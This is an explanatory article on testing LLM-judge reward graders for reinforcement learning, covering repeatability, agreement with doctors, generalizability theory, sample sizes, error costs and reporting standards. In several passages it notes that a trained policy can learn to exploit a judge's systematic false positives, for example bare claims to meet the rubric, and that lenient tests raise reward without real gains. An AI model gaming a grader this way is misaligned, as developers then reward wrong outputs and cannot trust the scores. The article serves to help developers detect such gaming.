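A reinforcement learning algorithm raises the task-completion rate automatically, using grades it already has. Improving a grader's agreement with experts takes new labels from outside the training loop, which cost money. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single training task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000. An LLM judge can replace few of the labels. In Li's study, a comparison of two versions on 80 tasks with known outcomes had a confidence interval 14.9 points wide, and adding the judges' verdicts narrowed it only to 14.2. Testing repeatability needs no new labels, only computing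 time.

A grader also can't be judged on a single score. Of Li's three judges, GPT-6 Sol had the lowest median false-positive rate, 40% compared with about 66% for the other two. But its estimates of the change between versions had the largest average error, 5.1 points compared with 2.9 and 3.3. A developer might therefore choose GPT-6 Sol if the priority is to avoid rewarding wrong code, but a different judge to check whether a new version is better.

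The existing scores can rise without any improvement in the grader, for example if the developer drops the hard items. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where two LLM judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. If the judges disagreed on a tenth of the answers, removing those answers would cut human disagreement from about 5.6% to 3.2%. The policy would still produce answers like the ones removed.

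*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that prediction-powered inference, which adjusts a judge's average using a small labelled sample, fails when that sample isn't random.

A coarser scale has a similar effect. On one five-level score in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the LLM judge matched the experts' level exactly on 66.7% of 135 examples and was within one level on 98.5%. The researchers have a good reason to count near misses, and do so with weighted kappa (0.84). But if a developer merged levels to raise agreement, the grader would give more rollouts the same score and lose distinctions that GRPO needs.

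A grader that gives every output the same score is perfectly repeatable but useless for training. High repeatability can also hide less obvious failures. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score each of 300 answers from an old, weak language model three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its exact score on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. Inconsistent human ratings can't explain the gap, because the average correlation between two of the raters was 0.97.

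Completion rates can also rise without any real improvement, if the tasks get easier or the grader gets more lenient. In Zhang's experiment, the weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward with no matching gain on other tasks. So the observed completion rate is easier to raise than a grader's test results, but the true success rate may not be. Measuring the true rate requires the same outside labels or stricter tests that a developer needs to check the grader.

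### Completion under an independent check

A grader exists to train a policy that does the task, so task completion is the final standard for graders as well as policies. If one grader has a higher kappa but another yields a policy that solves more tasks under a strict check kept out of training, the developer should prefer the second.

This standard has practical limits. Developers get the result only after paying for training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs per task, which is more than most tasks cost to make. A poor result also doesn't show whether the grader, the tasks or the algorithm was at fault.

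The task-completion check also needs testing. Li compared two customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark that checks only whether the database ends up in the right state. GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks by that measure, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points higher. In nearly a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, GPT-6 Sol cited a written rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke that rule in every conversation, but the database check doesn't test for it.

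Li takes the database as the reference, and by that standard the judge picked the worse agent. A company that cared about the rule could reasonably decide that the judge was more accurate. The developer has to decide what counts as completing the task before using completion to compare graders.

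## How can the three tests be run together on one grader?

Running the three tests on the same outputs takes fewer labels than running them on different outputs, because one set of labels shows both how far the raters agree and how often the judge is wrong. It also helps explain each apparent error. If the judge contradicts a doctor about an answer, for example, the judge might give a different verdict next time, another doctor might agree with the judge, or the judge might be wrong every time. To tell these apart, the developer needs several gradings and several doctors' labels for the same answer.

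### A study of the bicarbonate grader

Suppose a developer is training a policy on medical questions, including the bicarbonate one, and wants to test the LLM judge. The main sample has 300 answers, with four rollouts from the current policy on each of 75 random questions. It needs several rollouts per question because GRPO compares rollouts on the same question.

- Three doctors independently mark every rubric item for all 300 answers, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
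- A few weeks later, the developer puts 60 of the answers back into each doctor's queue.
- The judge grades each answer nine times, three times with each of three wordings of its instructions.
- A separate set contains edge cases with known verdicts, such as Spanish translations of good answers and bare claims to meet the rubric.

The doctors do 1,080 readings, which takes 90 hours at five minutes each. The judge does 2,700 gradings of the main sample.

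For each rubric item on each answer, the developer can then compare the doctors' labels with the judge's repeated verdicts:

| | Doctors agree | Doctors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge always gives the same verdict** | If it contradicts the doctors, look for a systematic error | The judge applies one reading of the item, so decide whether it is the right one |
| **Judge changes its verdict** | Simplify the judge's task or take a majority vote | The item is probably ambiguous, so rewrite it |

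The cases to read first are those where all three doctors agree and the judge contradicts them all nine times, because a policy may be able to learn those errors.

### Where differences in scores come from

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variance in scores among its sources. Suppose the doctors' total scores for the answers, rescaled to a variance of 1, have these components:

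| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.60 | Some answers are better than others |
| Raters | 0.05 | Some doctors are harsher on every answer |
| Answer-by-rater | 0.15 | Doctors differ over particular answers |
| Repeats | 0.20 | A doctor gives the same answer a different score on another day |

The developer can estimate the components from differences between scores. Half the average squared difference between one doctor's two scores for an answer is 0.20, which is the variance from repeats. The same calculation for scores from two different doctors gives 0.40, so differences between doctors add 0.20. Differences in the doctors' overall averages account for 0.05 of this, and disagreements about particular answers account for the other 0.15. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that one score per answer from each doctor would not be enough to separate the last two rows of the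 table.

A sample of three doctors gives only a rough estimate of how much doctors in general differ. Small samples can also produce negative variance estimates, which researchers usually set to zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring.

### More raters or more repeats?

The *index of dependability*, $\Phi$, is the share of variance that comes from the answers when the developer averages the scores of $n_r$ raters who each grade $n_k$ times:

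$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{ar}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_r n_k}}$$

The four variances are those of answers, raters, answer-by-rater and repeats, in the order of the table above.

| Design | Gradings per answer | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor, once | 1 | 0.60 |
| One doctor, six times | 6 | 0.72 |
| Three doctors, once each | 3 | 0.82 |
| Three doctors, twice each | 6 | 0.86 |
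| Six doctors, once each | 6 | 0.90 |

A single doctor could never get above 0.75, however many times they graded each answer, because repeats don't average out that doctor's harshness or opinions. Adding raters therefore helps more here than adding repeats.

For a fixed number of gradings, spreading them over more raters never lowers dependability. But repeats can be the better purchase when raters are mostly inconsistent with themselves and a new rater is expensive. If the last three components were 0.02, 0.03 and 0.35, one doctor grading six times would reach 0.85, compared with 0.82 for three doctors grading once. If bringing in a rater costs $c_r$ per answer and each grading costs $c_g$, the most efficient number of gradings per rater is

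$$n_k = \sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_g}\cdot\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{ar}^2}}$$

With the original components, the second fraction is 1. If recruiting and training a doctor costs nine times as much per answer as a single grading, each doctor should grade each answer three times.

Under GRPO, a rater's overall harshness doesn't matter if the same rater grades the whole group. Leaving out $\sigma_r^2$ gives the *generalizability coefficient*, which is 0.63 for one grading.

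LLM judges can differ even more than the doctors in this example. In Sunkavalli's audit of 12 judges, essays and their prompts accounted for 60.2% of the variance in scores, judges' harshness for 16.7%, judges' differences over particular essays and prompts for 15.3%, and repeated grading for 7.8%. By the formula, one judge grading six times would have a dependability of 0.64, and three judges grading twice each would have 0.83. But averaging doesn't remove errors that judges share, and 11 of the 12 were harsher than the human reference.

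In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reached a similar result for the average score on a safety benchmark. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, about 80% of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions helped most. But when a judge favours one of two policies, adding questions can't correct the comparison. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, only adding judges can reduce this kind of error.

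None of these formulas can measure a single judge with a single prompt. If the judge never varies, its errors blend into the other components, as Zhu (2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. The developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with trusted labels or vary the judge in some way, which is why the study uses three wordings. The developer also has to analyze the doctors' scores separately from the judge's, so that the judge's consistency doesn't make the doctors look more consistent than they are.

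### How many outputs does the study need?

*Repeatability.* Two gradings per answer are enough to estimate pair disagreement but too few to estimate the flip rate, because an item that really splits 50/50 would show a flip rate of only 25% on average. If an item's verdict changes between two gradings on 24 of 300 answers, pair disagreement is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 12%. With four changes in 50 answers, the interval is 3% to 19%. Settling one borderline verdict takes many more gradings, since three "no" verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true "no" share of 11% to 60%.

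*Rater agreement.* The standard error of kappa is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers. For the two policies in the earlier kappa example, it gives these results:

| | Strong policy (κ = 0.44) | Weaker policy (κ = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval with 100 answers | 0.12 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 95% interval with 300 answers | 0.26 to 0.63 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
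| Answers needed for a margin of ±0.10 | about 1,070 | about 140 |

Only wrong answers provide information about false positives. Suppose the doctors' majority says that 240 of the 300 answers meet a rubric item and 60 don't. If the judge accepts six of the 60 and rejects 12 of the 240, the false-positive rate is 10% (interval 5% to 20%), the false-negative rate is 5% (3% to 9%) and J is 0.85, give or take 0.08. Labelling more random answers improves the false-positive estimate slowly, because only one in five will be wrong.

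These intervals are too narrow if errors on the same question tend to occur together. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, $n$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite, the study's 300 answers would be worth about 116. Zhu's experiment shows the effect on real verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and the correct verdicts were known because Zhu had constructed the answers. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing. The interval was 5.5% to 15.5% after allowing for errors that clustered by question, but would have been about 8% to 13% if every verdict had been independent. A developer can allow for clusters by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

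Simple confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of judge and prompt. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this uncertainty.

### When the judge makes no errors

A judge might pass every edge case of some kind. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

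$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. No errors in 300 cases means the error rate is probably below about 1%. With 30 cases, the limit is about 10%.

The limit applies only to cases of the kind sampled. A judge that rejects 300 answers that merely claim to meet the rubric could still accept every answer that gives two contradictory doses. The cases also have to be independent, because 300 small variations on ten texts may provide little more evidence than ten cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

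A grader with a false-positive rate of only 1% can still reward many wrong outputs during training. If half of the 5.3 million outputs in the DeepSeek run had been wrong, such a grader would have rewarded about 26,000 of them.

### Why no single threshold suits every grader

Reliability, like kappa, depends on the answers as well as the judge, and it falls when the answers vary less in quality. This makes it hard to give developers the kind of rule they would like, such as "use the judge if its reliability is above 0.7".

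Zhu simulated this with KR-20, a common reliability coefficient. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied. On the real answers, it was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the error-free ones, so a cut-off of 0.7 would have rejected a perfect grader.

Error rates are a better basis for a decision, but how low they need to be depends on the cost of each error. Suppose two judges each grade 500 correct and 500 wrong answers:

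| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 5% |
| J | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 110 | 75 |
| Total cost if a false positive costs 10 | 200 | 525 |

Judge X becomes the better choice once a false positive is about twice as harmful as a false negative, which is probably the case for a rubric item about a dangerous dose. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers disagree on this choice. Plesner and colleagues advise developers to make sure accepted outputs are right, while Rad and colleagues advise them to maximise J.

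This calculation doesn't work for an exploitable false positive, because training makes the error more common. If the judge repeatedly accepts a kind of wrong output that the policy can produce, the developer should fix that error, even if it is rare at first.

Human performance can also help set a standard. Zheng and colleagues used it to choose a threshold for medical answers. Physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, and other physicians found that these met an average of 10.2 of the 30 rubric items, so the researchers set the threshold at ten. If they had required half the items, about three quarters of the physicians' answers would have failed. For a judge, the comparable standard is how well one doctor's labels match the other doctors' labels.

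### An order of work

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests, because they can reveal faults that would waste the doctors' time.

1. **Grade outputs with obvious verdicts.** The reference answer should pass, and an empty answer or a tenfold overdose should fail. If not, repair the grader before doing anything else. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for every task, and warns that when a strong model never passes a task, the task is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.
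2. **Regrade about 50 outputs.** Count unreadable verdicts as well as changed ones. Zhu's software couldn't read the verdicts on 30 of 210 answers, and the failures wiped out two whole questions. If verdicts often change, lower the temperature, have the judge grade one rubric item at a time, or use a majority vote.
3. **Run the edge cases.** If the judge accepts a wrong output, add a rule or change its instructions, then repeat the first step to make sure that correct answers still pass.
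4. **Have the doctors label 30 to 50 answers.** Where they disagree, ask for their reasons and rewrite the rubric item. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.
5. **Run the full study on new answers.** Answers that helped to improve the rubric or the judge's instructions will make both look too good. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for LLM judges, likewise recommends confirming the chosen settings on separate data. If the judge still makes errors, see which rubric items they come from. In Zhu's study, five of 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines could have helped a great deal. If the errors are widespread, try another judge or leave out the tasks it can't grade.
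6. **Repeat the tests during training.** Use outputs from later checkpoints, and test again whenever the grader changes.

A small team can start with much less than the full study. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early improvements tend to be large enough to show up in a small sample.

### What to report

Studies of reward graders often leave out details that other developers would need to judge the results. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol based on problems they found in their survey:

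| Subject | What to report | A reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Its version, settings and the share of outputs it can read, and separately the grader for the final evaluation | Two configurations of math-verify disagreed on half of the answers |
| Grader errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors follow a pattern; results of attacks; unreadable verdicts | Errors can change as the policy does |
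| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; results from several runs | Only five of ten runs with one judge collapsed |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with useless rewards; tests newer than the model | Random rewards improved one model |
| Labels from the policy itself | How often the rewards are right, not only the labels | The two can differ widely |
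| Data | Audited labels, and the grader's published verdicts and code | 62% of one set of labels needed correcting |

Results with random rewards are a strong reason to do comparison runs. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model may have gained because it had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of their text. A developer who tested only that model could conclude that a useless grader worked, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

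The row on labels from the policy covers training without an answer key, where the policy's most common answer serves as the correct one. In one study, only 37% of these labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right. Even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly earned no reward.

The protocol doesn't explicitly call for measuring repeatability or agreement between raters, so a developer should add pair disagreement and kappa, with intervals. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* does call for measuring the reliability of the human scores that a judge is meant to predict. Zhu recommends reporting error rates both overall and for each checklist point, and reporting how much the answers vary alongside any reliability coefficient.

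Developers' own guides are more practical but less exact:

| | Gupta and Joshi | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | No separate measure | Grade several answers to check stability | Says that LLM judges vary, but gives no test |
| Rater agreement | Audit the labels | Treat expert grades as the truth | Two experts should reach the same verdict |
| Edge cases | Attack model graders | Add cases as they appear | Include cases where a behaviour should and shouldn't occur |
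| Accuracy | Error rates with an interval | Check that better answers score higher | Calibrate judges against experts |
| Changes over time | Measure at the start and end of training | Compare judge scores with expert evaluations | Read transcripts regularly |

OpenAI's check on the order of answers is close to what GRPO needs, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many answers to test or how many errors to tolerate. For evaluations, Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once a grading system is robust. In training, though, the policy learns from the grader's mistakes, so a developer would need to review outputs more often.

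OpenAI's advice on testing still applies even though it has withdrawn the product, but a grader has to be replaced when its model is retired. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini, the judge in several of the studies above, on 14 January 2027. Anyone training against it will need a new judge, and can test the replacement on the same doctors' labels and edge cases.
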